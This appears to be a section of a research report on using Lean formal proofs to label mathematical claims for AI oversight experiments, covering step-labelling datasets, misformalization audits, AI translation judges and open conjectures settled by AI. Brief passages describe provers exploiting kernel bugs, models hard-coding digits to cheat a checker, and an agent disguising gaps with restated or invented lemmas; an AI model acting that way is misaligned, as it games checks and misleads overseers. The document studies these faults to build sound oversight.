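Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem because of a bug in a function that cuts up strings. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

The known exploits relied on specially crafted input, so they give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs that Lean has accepted. They matter more when the prover is a capable model with an incentive to get its proof accepted, because such models can find kernel bugs. Experimenters can reduce the risk by checking proofs with several independent kernels and rechecking accepted proofs after each release. If a grader accepts proofs of both a conjecture and its negation, something in the checking system is broken.

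### Labels for a judge who reads ordinary prose

Most judges cannot read Lean, but an experimenter can use it to check their verdicts. In the simplest design, two models debate in ordinary prose whether a mathematical statement is true, and the experimenter has a Lean proof of the statement or of its negation. The proof establishes the correct answer independently of what the debaters write.

Prose proofs are harder to label, because a true theorem can have a bad proof. The experimenter needs to know whether each sentence follows from the previous ones, and Lean cannot check prose. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) solve this by having a model write each step of its proof in both prose and Lean. They asked Claude models to prove about 17,800 theorems, many of them chosen for difficulty, with a single attempt at each.

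Lean checked the proof only after the model had finished it, and the model never saw Lean's response. If it had, it would have repaired its mistakes or given up, and the researchers would have lost the errors they wanted to label. If every step passed, and a second model confirmed that the prose matched the Lean version, all the steps were labeled "correct". Otherwise, the steps before the first failure were labeled "correct", and the failed step and everything after it were labeled "incorrect". In one six-step proof, step 5 assumed without justification that an operation left an element of a group unchanged, so steps 5 and 6 were labeled "incorrect".

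A Lean step can also fail because the model wrote faulty code for sound mathematics. The second model read the error message and decided which kind of failure it was. It had one chance to repair faulty syntax without changing the mathematics. After filtering, the researchers had 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 contained an error. The proofs had 152,005 steps in total, all labelled without human annotators.

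The researchers checked the labels by having Claude Opus 5 review proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those 20 had failed for reasons specific to Lean, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. The researchers removed every proof whose first failure was of this kind. These made up over a third of the failures.

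This did not remove all the wrong labels. In each of the two largest categories that remained, Claude judged 13 of 30 supposedly faulty steps to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that most of these steps were correct but had failed in Lean, and that the second model had misclassified them. In an oversight experiment, a judge who correctly approved such a step would be marked wrong. The "correct" labels are much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones, so an experimenter should have mathematicians review a sample of the steps labelled "incorrect".

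Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the labels to train small models to judge proofs written only in prose. Their scoring rule gives no credit for the step labels on a flawed proof if the judge approves every step. For a proof with an error, let $R_c$ be the share of the correct steps that the judge labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The reward is

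$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V,$$

where $V$ is 1 if the judge's verdict on the whole proof is right and 0 otherwise. In the six-step example, a judge who flags only step 6 has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0.5$. Its overall verdict is right, so the reward is $0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65$. For a proof without errors, the judge gets credit for the steps only if it approves all of them.

The researchers tested the judges on 200 proofs of theorems kept out of the training data. A model with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 48.2 percent of these proofs before training and 74.7 percent afterwards. The same model, trained for as long on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels, reached 60.3 percent. The Lean-trained judge also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. On a benchmark of proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, its balanced accuracy,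 which gives equal weight to sound and flawed proofs, was 66.4 percent, against 57.0 percent for the judge trained on human labels. It scored lower on ProcessBench, 74.9 against 83.0, a benchmark that resembles the human-labelled training data and is more lenient about missing justifications.

The improvement was less impressive when the judge had to choose among proofs. Given 16 attempts at one of these Olympiad-level problems, it picked a correct proof 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for random choice. The 200 test proofs came from the same Claude models as the training data, so the outside benchmarks are better evidence of general ability. Four commercial models scored between 71.7 and 80.3 percent on the test proofs, and all four disagreed with the labels on the same 26. Those proofs may be difficult to judge, or their labels may be wrong.

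### When the prover skips over the error

Many prose proofs are written without a Lean version, and translating one afterwards can hide its errors. Suppose a proof that $n$ is even whenever $n^2$ is even first infers that $n$ is divisible by 4, then concludes that $n$ is even. The first inference is false, as $n = 2$ shows. But if the translator states only the theorem in Lean and leaves out the intermediate step, a strong prover will find a valid proof that doesn't use the false step, and Lean will accept the theorem even though the prose proof is wrong.

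*FaithSieve* is a system for finding the first error in a prose proof while avoiding this problem. A language model breaks the proof into small inferences and estimates which are suspicious. It turns those into separate claims, such as "if $n^2$ is even, then $n$ is divisible by 4", and translates most of them into Lean. A prover then tries to prove each translated claim or its negation, depending on which seems more likely. If it finds no proof within ten minutes, the result is "inconclusive", because failing to prove a claim does not make it false.

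Before the prover starts, another check scores how faithfully the Lean statement expresses the claim:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{premises}} \times S_{\text{conclusion}}} \times S_{\text{overall}}.$$

Each component lies between 0 and 1. A statement with all the right premises but a badly altered conclusion might score 1 and 0.25 on the first two components. Even with an overall rating of 0.8, its final score would be only $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The system revises statements that score too low, and discards the Lean evidence if revision fails.

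Wang and colleagues tested *FaithSieve* on proofs that GPT-4o had written for 350 algebra and number theory problems. Doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error in each flawed proof. The table gives the percentage of proofs for which the system identified the step with the first error, or correctly found no error.

| Version of the system | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
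| The model judges the proof directly | 72.3 | 53.7 |
| Small inferences, judged without Lean | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Lean, without splitting the steps | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Lean, with the faithfulness check loosened | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Full system | 81.4 | 74.0 |

For GPT-5.4, Lean helped only when the system both split the steps and checked the translations. Without either safeguard, the model did worse than when it judged the proof directly. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from splitting the steps. On a second set of 200 university-level problems, GPT-5.4 scored 84.5 percent with the full system and 75.0 percent when it judged the proofs directly.

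The faithfulness check is a language model and often misses bad translations. Two human experts reviewed 135 of the Lean statements and found 20 unfaithful. The check had accepted 13 of those 20. *FaithSieve* gets nearly one proof in five wrong, so it is too unreliable to supply the correct labels for an experiment. It is better suited to helping a judge in an experiment where the labels come from somewhere else. Writing the prose and the Lean version together, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do, links each sentence more directly to its label, but it works only for proofs that a model writes for the purpose.

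### Lean as an answer key

Lean meets fewer of the nine requirements in full than a chess tablebase does, because it gives a label only after someone has found a proof, while a tablebase gives the value of every position it covers.

| Property | How well Lean meets it |
|---|---|
| Exactness | Very high for accepted proofs, apart from bugs in the kernel or the grader. A rejected proof does not show that the theorem is false. |
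| Coverage | Limited to statements that people can express with Mathlib and short additional definitions, and that someone has proved or disproved. Lean's axioms may not settle every statement. |
| Speed | Checking is automatic, though a large proof can exhaust the checker. Finding a proof can take far longer, and Adamczewski allows models up to 72 hours. |
| Low cost | Checking requires no human labour. In *OEIS OPEN*, models spent an average of $6 to $10 on each conjecture they resolved. |
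| Fresh supply | Good. Mathematicians keep posing new problems, and models can write new proofs of old theorems. Published proofs may enter training data. |
| Difficulty scale | None built in. Experimenters have to use substitutes, such as a model's difficulty rating or the money spent before a model succeeded. |
| Step-level truth | Complete for formal steps. Labels for prose steps depend on the match between the two versions, and "incorrect" labels are often wrong. |
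| Independence | The kernel does not rely on the judged model's opinion. Other models may write the formal statements or classify the failures, and a strong prover may attack the kernel. |

The remaining property is fidelity, which means that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The kernel cannot check this, because it only checks whether the proof establishes that statement.

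## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

Someone has to translate each problem from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, and a small slip can change the problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so $3 - 5 = 0$. A translator who writes "$a - b + b = a$ for all natural numbers" has written a false statement, because $3 - 5 + 5 = 5$. Lean will accept a valid proof that the statement is false, but that proof is about Lean's subtraction, not ordinary arithmetic.

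A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the informal problem. In an oversight experiment where the judge reads prose and the label comes from Lean, a misformalization can lead the experimenter to mark a correct verdict as wrong.

Lean cannot check prose, so a person has to read both the prose and the formal statement and decide what the problem's author meant. This step still needs human judgement, which experimenters largely chose formal proofs to avoid, but it is easier than judging the answer. An expert who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can often tell whether a short formula expresses it, so the labels can still cover results that experts cannot prove.

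### Where the meaning changes

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations by where the error arises. In a translation error, the prose is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version doesn't match it. In an underspecified problem, the prose is accurate but omits something specialists take for granted. In a source error, the prose itself doesn't match what its author intended. Contributors to the collection have corrected 291 misformalizations, which *Formal Conjectures* divides into six types.

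| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Number corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The translator drops a condition or uses the wrong logical connective. | 140 (48%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The translator overlooks how Lean defines an object or operation, such as subtraction. | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Syntactic | Misplaced brackets or similar slips change how Lean reads the formula. | 9 (3%) |
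| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on an unstated condition. | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The wording changed as later texts repeated the problem. | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine mathematical mistake. | 1 (0.3%) |

One translation error was to define polynomials with odd coefficients in Lean by requiring every coefficient to be odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, so any claim about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" was vacuously true. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

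One problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green was underspecified. If two sets of whole numbers between 1 and $N$ each have at least $N^{0.49}$ members, must some number from the first set and some number from the second add up to a composite number? Green meant the question for large $N$, but the first Lean version covered every $N$ from 1 upwards. When $N = 1$, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the Lean statement was false for a reason unrelated to Green's question.

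The single mathematical error is in problem 728 on the Erdős Problems website, where Thomas Bloom collects questions that Paul Erdős posed. In the first Lean version, the problem is to decide whether, for any positive $\varepsilon$ and $C$, there are numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that $a$ and $b$ exceed $\varepsilon n$, $a + b$ exceeds $n + C \log n$, and $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, setting $a = b = n$ for a large $n$ meets every condition, because both products equal $(n!)^2$. The corrected version considers only small $\varepsilon$ and also requires $a + b$ to be less than $n$ plus a larger multiple of $\log n$. The problem's wording has attracted unusual attention because *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously.

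The shares in the table include only errors that people noticed. A Lean expert who knows little about the subject can correct a translation error more easily than a source error, so the true share of source errors may be higher than 5 percent.

### What did Erdős mean?

Erdős problem 978 concerns a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ that has whole-number coefficients and cannot be factored. The original question was whether $f(n)$ is $(k-2)$-power-free for infinitely many $n$, meaning that no prime raised to the power $k-2$ divides it. People tried several times to state this in Lean and found that the question needed more conditions.

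One reason is the case $k = 3$, where the power is 1, so no prime may divide $f(n)$. That leaves only the values 1 and −1, which a polynomial of degree 3 takes only finitely often. The values of a polynomial may also all share a factor, even if the polynomial itself does not factor. For example, the values of $n^2 + n + 2$ are always even. If the shared factor is a large enough power of a prime, no $n$ qualifies.

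The revised question requires that $k$ is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime $p$ there is some $n$ for which $p^{k-2}$ does not divide $f(n)$. Formalization improved the informal problem here, since the original wording left readers to supply these exceptions. The Lean file has kept changing too. According to its documentation, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, a related theorem that Erdős proved now requires a positive leading coefficient, which an earlier version of the file did not.

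Problem 124 led to a public dispute. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement from *Formal Conjectures* to Aristotle, a theorem prover made by Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement, because something seemed wrong with it. The Lean version did contain an unintended extra condition that might have made the theorem easier. Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the error did no harm.

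The more serious problem was in the source. Bloom explained in the same discussion that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Erdős published in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper he wrote with three colleagues, and Aristotle's proof did not seem to apply to it. Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem in the later collections. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's view that Erdős had left out a key condition, without which the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion.

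Aristotle's proof therefore validly answered a question that Erdős had published, but mathematicians still doubted that it was the question he meant. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him. An oversight experiment can avoid this dispute because the experimenter chooses what the judge reads. If the judge and the debaters receive the easier version in full, with a warning to take it literally, the label is right whatever Erdős intended. The experimenter needs the prose to match the Lean statement, and can rewrite the prose until it does.

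### An audit of 100 statements

*Formal Conjectures* includes frozen sets of 100 statements so that researchers can compare provers on the same problems. One set is a random sample of statements that are not open conjectures. Half are established research results, 34 are simple tests of definitions, and the rest are library lemmas and textbook problems. After releasing the set, the maintainers audited all 100 statements by hand and with language models and identified 14 as unfaithful, a count they treat as a minimum.

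Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. They therefore hardly distort a prover's score as a measure of proving ability, but solving one does not necessarily prove the original result.

Four of the 100 statements were impossible to prove as written, so even a perfect prover could solve only 96. Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean had the best reported result, solving 68, or 71 percent of the provable statements.

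The remaining three were weaker than the original claims. They can raise a prover's score by giving it credit without a proof of the intended result. At most two of them had a trivial shortcut. Even if a prover solved all three, its score would be only 3 points too high. That error is small compared with the range of scores, from 22 to 68, but larger than the 2-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and the next-best system.

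The same errors can do more damage when the experimenter is scoring a judge. If the formal version of a true theorem is false, a prover may prove its negation, and the theorem is then labeled "false". A judge who correctly accepts the theorem is marked wrong. If the formal version is weaker than the original claim, a prover may prove it even though the original is false. The claim is then labeled "true", and the experiment rewards a judge who wrongly accepts it. Even the seven statements that barely affect a prover's score are a risk here, because a small shift in meaning can turn a true statement into a false one. To allow for wrong labels in their analysis, experimenters first need an audit like this one to estimate how many there are.

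The error rate may be higher among open conjectures, because they have no proofs that might expose a mistake. Contributors have already proved almost all the test and library statements, which made up 43 of the 100. The prover presented in *h1* (2026) proved eight targets from *Formal Conjectures*, two of them only after someone had corrected the statements. Mistakes are probably more common among the conjectures that AI systems solve than in the collection as a whole, because a mistake often makes a hard problem easy.

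The maintainers never correct a frozen set after its release. They put corrections in the next version, which keeps older results comparable but leaves known errors in the frozen set. Anyone using a frozen set in an experiment should therefore check the current version for corrections before relying on a label.

### Four defences

The easiest safeguard is to test each new definition. Contributors write and prove small theorems that should follow from it. For the definition of polynomials with odd coefficients, a test that $x + 1$ qualifies would have failed immediately. Tests and supporting lemmas make up 36 percent of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. Tests show that a definition behaves as expected, but a translator can still combine correct definitions into the wrong conjecture.

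Next, an AI prover tries to prove and disprove every statement. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does this regularly across the collection, and people who inspect its successes mostly find misformalizations. It found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős problem 918 because the draft required a quantity to equal a certain infinite number, while one of the original papers required only that the quantity be no greater than that number. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran four of Lean's automatic tactics on 200 research problems, and none were proved or refuted. This defence catches mistakes that make a statement easy to settle, but a wrong statement that is still hard to settle will pass.

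Reviewers can catch some of those. *Formal Conjectures* requires review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) takes 50 of its 68 conjectures from that collection and the other 18 from an automatic translation system, and one of its authors checked each of those 18 against the original problem. Yao and colleagues used two AI reviewers. One compared each statement with its source, while the other looked for ways Lean might interpret it differently. After up to two rounds of repairs, both reviewers passed 139 of the 200 statements outright, and at least one had minor reservations about each of the other 61. This result depends on how well AI agents judge meaning.

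The last safeguard is for a person to inspect every claimed solution. *Formal Conjectures* requires this for any proof of an open conjecture. The proof makes the inspection easier, because it shows which conditions the prover used and whether it relied on a special case that the statement's author would have excluded. Experts need to spend time only on statements that somebody claims to have settled. Because the statement existed before the claim, nobody could have adjusted its wording to suit the proof. After a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was announced in 2026, a formal proof confirmed it against the statement already in the collection.

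### Can a model do the review?

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) studied how well models judge translations. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each translation from 0 to 10 for faithfulness. A translation passed if Lean could compile it and both judges gave it at least 9.

Compiling in Lean did not ensure that a translation kept the statement's meaning. An agent that could see Lean's error messages and try again produced a translation that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but only 57.7 percent passed the check for faithfulness. In one failure, the agent replaced a condition on every loop in a region of the plane with one that never used the loop and was always true. Three human reviewers, deciding by majority, confirmed that 54 of the agent's 67 rejected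 translations were unfaithful.

The judges' verdict matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases on a random sample of another system's translations. The human reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other. For example, one textbook exercise is to prove that a group of matrices contains the identity matrix. Lean's library uses the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2.

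The judge did much worse on translations by two models released after it, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2, now judging alone, rejected 54 of their translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections and attributed only four to translation errors. That figure is uncertain because Claude reviewed some of its own translations, and the same review had missed about one in six of the errors that humans confirmed earlier.

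Lean provided evidence that does not depend on any reviewer's opinion. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other model. For nine of these pairs, Lean verified a proof that the two statements were equivalent. The two translations in one pair had identical text but received grades of 10 and 2.

Any two true theorems trivially imply each other, so Zhang and colleagues required the proof in each direction to use the other statement. The accepted proofs worked by expanding definitions or matching up conditions. Such a proof shows that the judge's verdict depended on something other than the statements' logical content, but it does not show that either translation is faithful to the textbook.

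A judge with a constant error rate also becomes less useful as translators improve. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, $m$ the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

Suppose $m$ and $f$ are both 10 percent. If 30 percent of the translations are unfaithful, 79 percent of the rejections are real errors. If only 1 percent are unfaithful, the figure drops to 8 percent, and a person who follows up the rejections will spend most of their time on false alarms.

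Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies, with little success. They asked GPT-5.2 to grade each rejected translation five more times. It still rejected 37 of the 50 translations that the review had cleared, and it accepted two of the four with real errors in most of the new grades. They also tried counting a translation as rejected only if Claude Sonnet 5 rejected it too. This still caught all four errors, but 29 of 49 false alarms remained. Supplying the relevant library definitions made almost no difference.

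When a model rejects a statement, an experimenter should therefore have a person check it rather than delete it automatically. Automatic deletion would remove many sound statements, especially those written in an unusual way, which was the most common reason for false alarms. A model's approval is not conclusive either. The faithfulness check in *FaithSieve* missed most of the bad translations that experts found, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the two newer models.

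Another option is to get two independent translations and have a prover try to prove them equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations and found a proof for 113. A person would have to examine the other 70. Two translators can also misread a problem in the same way, so someone must still compare at least one of the matching versions with the original prose.

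## Open conjectures whose answer no human knows

Once a formal statement matches the question a mathematician asked, an experimenter can ask a judge whether it is true before anyone knows the answer. The answer therefore cannot leak, and no expert has to supply it. If a person or an AI system later finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, the experimenter can label the conjecture true or false.

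Erdős problem 125 was an open question until 2026. It concerns the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the set of those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The sums have gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, members of the first set below $3^5 = 243$ are at most 121, and members of the second set below $4^4 = 256$ are at most 85, so no sum lies from 207 to 242.

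*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent at Google DeepMind settled the question in Lean after it had been open for 30 years. The agent used gaps beside ever closer pairs of powers to prove that the lower density of the sums is zero, which means that for any share above zero, however small, there are arbitrarily large values of $N$ for which the sums make up less than that share of the numbers up to $N$. Before that proof, an experimenter could have shown a judge an argument for each answer without knowing which answer was right.

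### Proofs and computed objects

Two other benchmarks of open problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, require an object that a program can test, such as a graph with unusual properties or an exact formula for a known number. They suit problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski, whose *OEIS OPEN* requires Lean proofs instead, points out that most open problems need a proof of a general statement and have no such object.

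Passing the test may also not prove that an answer is correct. HorizonMath compares a proposed formula with a numerical value calculated to many digits. A formula that agrees is probably right, but the agreement could be a coincidence, and a model could cheat by writing the digits into the formula. HorizonMath uses a language model to catch such cheating, so its labels depend partly on an AI judge. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, each of the 50 problems needs its own checking program. In July 2026 the organizers removed two problems because the checking programs did not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

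The most serious limitation of these checks for an oversight experiment is that they can confirm a solution but cannot show that none exists. If no graph with the required properties exists, every submission fails, and the failures look the same as those caused by a lack of skill. A judge who correctly said that no such graph existed would never get credit for it. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10 to 40 percent of its problems are unsolvable. In Lean, however, a prover can settle a false conjecture by proving its negation.

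One advantage of computed objects is that a model can submit them without translating its reasoning into Lean. In *OEIS OPEN*, a model may find a correct argument but still fail because it cannot formalize it.

### How many conjectures AI systems settle

The agent that settled problem 125 is part of the AlphaProof Nexus system. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write draft proofs in Lean that still contain gaps. A cheaper model ranks the drafts, the search continues from the more promising ones, and AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in *Formal Conjectures*, with a limit of 3,000 rounds of drafting per problem. They also ran it on the 492 conjectures that *OEIS OPEN* later adopted. Gemini had picked these from a pool of 2,649, with instructions to avoid famous problems and choose good candidates for automated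 proof.

Adamczewski gave the same 492 conjectures to ordinary language models that had a command line, a text editor and a display of their remaining budget. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture and could spend up to $50 on it. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 percent, GPT-5.5 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. On a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200, the share settled ranged from 29 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44 percent for Claude Fable 5.

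*Formal Conjectures* includes a random sample of 100 statements drawn from those it listed as open. Every system's score on this set was 0 percent at release by definition, because all problems with known solutions had been moved to another category. Since then, 17 of the 100 have been reclassified as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, one follows from a newly settled related conjecture, and three had already been settled in the literature when they were listed as open.

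Yao and colleagues tested whether seven AI agents could solve 40 problems that people or other AI systems had already solved during 2026. The agents had three hours for each attempt. In the closed-book condition, they could not look anything up. In the frozen condition, they could search only material made public before 6 January 2026, when none of the problems had been solved. In the live condition, they could search the whole web.

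| Problems | Who tried, and the limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 open statements from *Formal Conjectures* | Three Google systems, modest budgets | 0 |
| The same 100 | Anyone, with no common limit | 14, and 3 more that had been settled earlier |
| 353 statements of Erdős problems | AlphaProof Nexus, 3,000 rounds | 9 (2.5%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) |
| The same 492 | Claude Opus 4.8, $50 | 147 (30%) |
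| 100 of the 492 | Claude Fable 5, $200 | 44 (44%) |
| 40 problems solved in 2026 | Seven agents, three hours, closed-book | 0 to 7 |
| The same 40 | The same agents with the live web | 1 to 27 |

Part of the variation comes from how much attention the problems had received. AlphaProof Nexus settled a larger share of the OEIS conjectures than of the Erdős problems, which many mathematicians know. For 47 percent of the OEIS conjectures, the entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of the whole set. An open conjecture may therefore be well within human ability and remain open only because no one has worked on it. To test oversight on problems beyond human ability, an experimenter needs some evidence that capable people have tried to solve them and failed.

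The two results on the full OEIS set differ for other reasons. One is that Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the main model in AlphaProof Nexus. The comparison also somewhat overstates Claude's advantage. Human reviewers confirmed that the 44 statements AlphaProof Nexus proved were faithful, but nobody reviewed Claude's 147, and faulty statements tend to be easier to settle. Claude's higher score did not come from a larger budget, since Adamczewski puts the cost at about $10 per settled conjecture for both systems.

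Elaborate search seems to matter less than the underlying model. Tsoukalas and colleagues later tested a basic agent that only drafted proofs and read Lean's error messages, and it also settled all nine Erdős problems that their fuller system had settled. The fuller system was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. The comparison covers only those nine problems, so it doesn't show how many the basic agent would have settled by itself.

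Larger budgets settle more conjectures, but with diminishing returns. In Adamczewski's runs, each tenfold increase in spending settled roughly another 10 percent of the conjectures, with no clear plateau at $200. For the Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on each success, not counting what they spent on the 344 failures.

Some agents did not use all the time they had. In Yao and colleagues' first closed-book runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped after less than a minute and solved nothing. When the researchers kept resuming its sessions, it solved four problems, although most of its attempts still stalled long before the three hours ran out. With the same resuming, GPT-6.1-sol typically used the full three hours and went from two solved problems to seven. The problems in this set are probably also harder than most OEIS conjectures. Yao and colleagues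 rated 37 of the 40 at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of importance. The other three, which people had solved with short constructions, account for 44 of the 53 solutions that agents found without the live web.

Search helped only when there was a solution to find. Adamczewski gave models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, and their scores did not improve. Frozen search did not help consistently in Yao and colleagues' tests either. With the live web, the agents produced 181 accepted solutions across all runs, and in 167 of those cases they had fetched a published solution. On Erdős problem 152, which AlphaProof Nexus had already settled, agents failed in all 28 attempts without the live web and succeeded in 11 of 14 with it.

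An "open" label can go out of date during an experiment. Three of the live-web runs each produced an accepted proof for one of ten further problems that Yao and colleagues listed as open. They report that no agent solved an open problem that lacked a published solution, so a solution to at least one of the ten had apparently been published by the time of those runs.

### Three famous claims

Mathematicians have also used statements in *Formal Conjectures* to check announcements about well-known problems. In 2026, AI systems helped produce claimed solutions to three of these problems, and each formal statement predated the claim.

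The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that send each point in space to another point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches volume around a point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes the map out in full. With $u = 1 + xy$, it sends $(x, y, z)$ to the point with coordinates

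$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= u^3 z + y^2 u\,(1 + 3u),\\
F_2 &= y + 3x u^2 z + 3x y^2 (1 + 3u),\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z.
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse, because it sends three different points, $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same point, $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. A reader can confirm this by hand. At the second point, for example, $u = -\tfrac12$, and the first coordinate of the image is $-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$.

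A Lean proof confirmed the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the map in Isabelle, a different proof assistant (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), so a bug in Lean's kernel could not have affected both results. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions. It is true in one dimension and remains open in two.

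The Hopf problem asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which is a consistent way to describe the region around every point with complex numbers. The ordinary sphere has one, and Alpöge announced in 2026 that the six-dimensional sphere does too. This claim has no three-line check like the one for the Jacobian conjecture, so formal verification matters more. Boris Alexeev published a Lean proof, and *Formal Conjectures* treats the result as confirmed against its earlier statement of the problem.

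The third claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The official statement of the Clay Millennium Prize Problem offers four alternatives, A to D. In A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. In C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in 2026. The proof does not show whether a flow can break down without an outside force, so A and B remain open.

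OpenAI published a Lean proof whose statement differs from the one in *Formal Conjectures* only in technical details such as notation and imports. The *Formal Conjectures* maintainers report the announcement and the matching statement, but they do not list the result as confirmed by a formal proof. Yao and colleagues count the problem among their 40 solved ones, which include only results backed by a Lean proof they compiled themselves or a finite object they checked exactly. This suggests that the proof has passed a check outside OpenAI. However, their benchmark uses Lean 4.33.1, so the proof is worth rechecking with a newer kernel.

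### Recording the verdict before the check

A claimed solution can serve as a test of oversight only if the judge commits to a verdict before the formal check is complete. For the Jacobian conjecture, that would have left very little time, because Lean repositories verifying the counterexample appeared on the day of the announcement. An experimenter who generates the claims can control the order:

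1. Fix the conjecture in prose and in Lean, along with the budget and deadline for settling it.
2. Ask the strong model whether the conjecture is true and have it write an argument in prose.
3. Record the judge's verdict and confidence, both unaided and under each oversight protocol.
4. Give the conjecture to provers that took no part in the argument, and have them search for a proof and a disproof.
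5. Score the verdicts on every conjecture that the provers settle, and report how many they do not.

The provers in step 4 need to be separate from the strong model to avoid a selection effect. If the only labels came from translating the strong model's own arguments into Lean, a conjecture would get a label only when the model was right about it. A judge who believed everything the model said would then be right on every labelled item. Independent provers can also settle conjectures that the strong model got wrong.

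The judge should give separate verdicts on the conjecture and on the argument, since a bad argument can reach a true conclusion. Tsoukalas and colleagues found two common faults in their agent's highest-ranked drafts on problems it had failed to settle. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the conjecture in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other drafts it presented an unproved lemma as an established result, but the researchers found that the agent had made the result up.

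In prose, a draft that relies on an unproved lemma could pass for a finished proof, which makes it good material for testing a judge. The Lean version shows exactly where the gap is. AlphaProof can sometimes prove that the lemma is false, which gives the experimenter a label for that step even if the conjecture stays open.

### What unsettled conjectures do to a score

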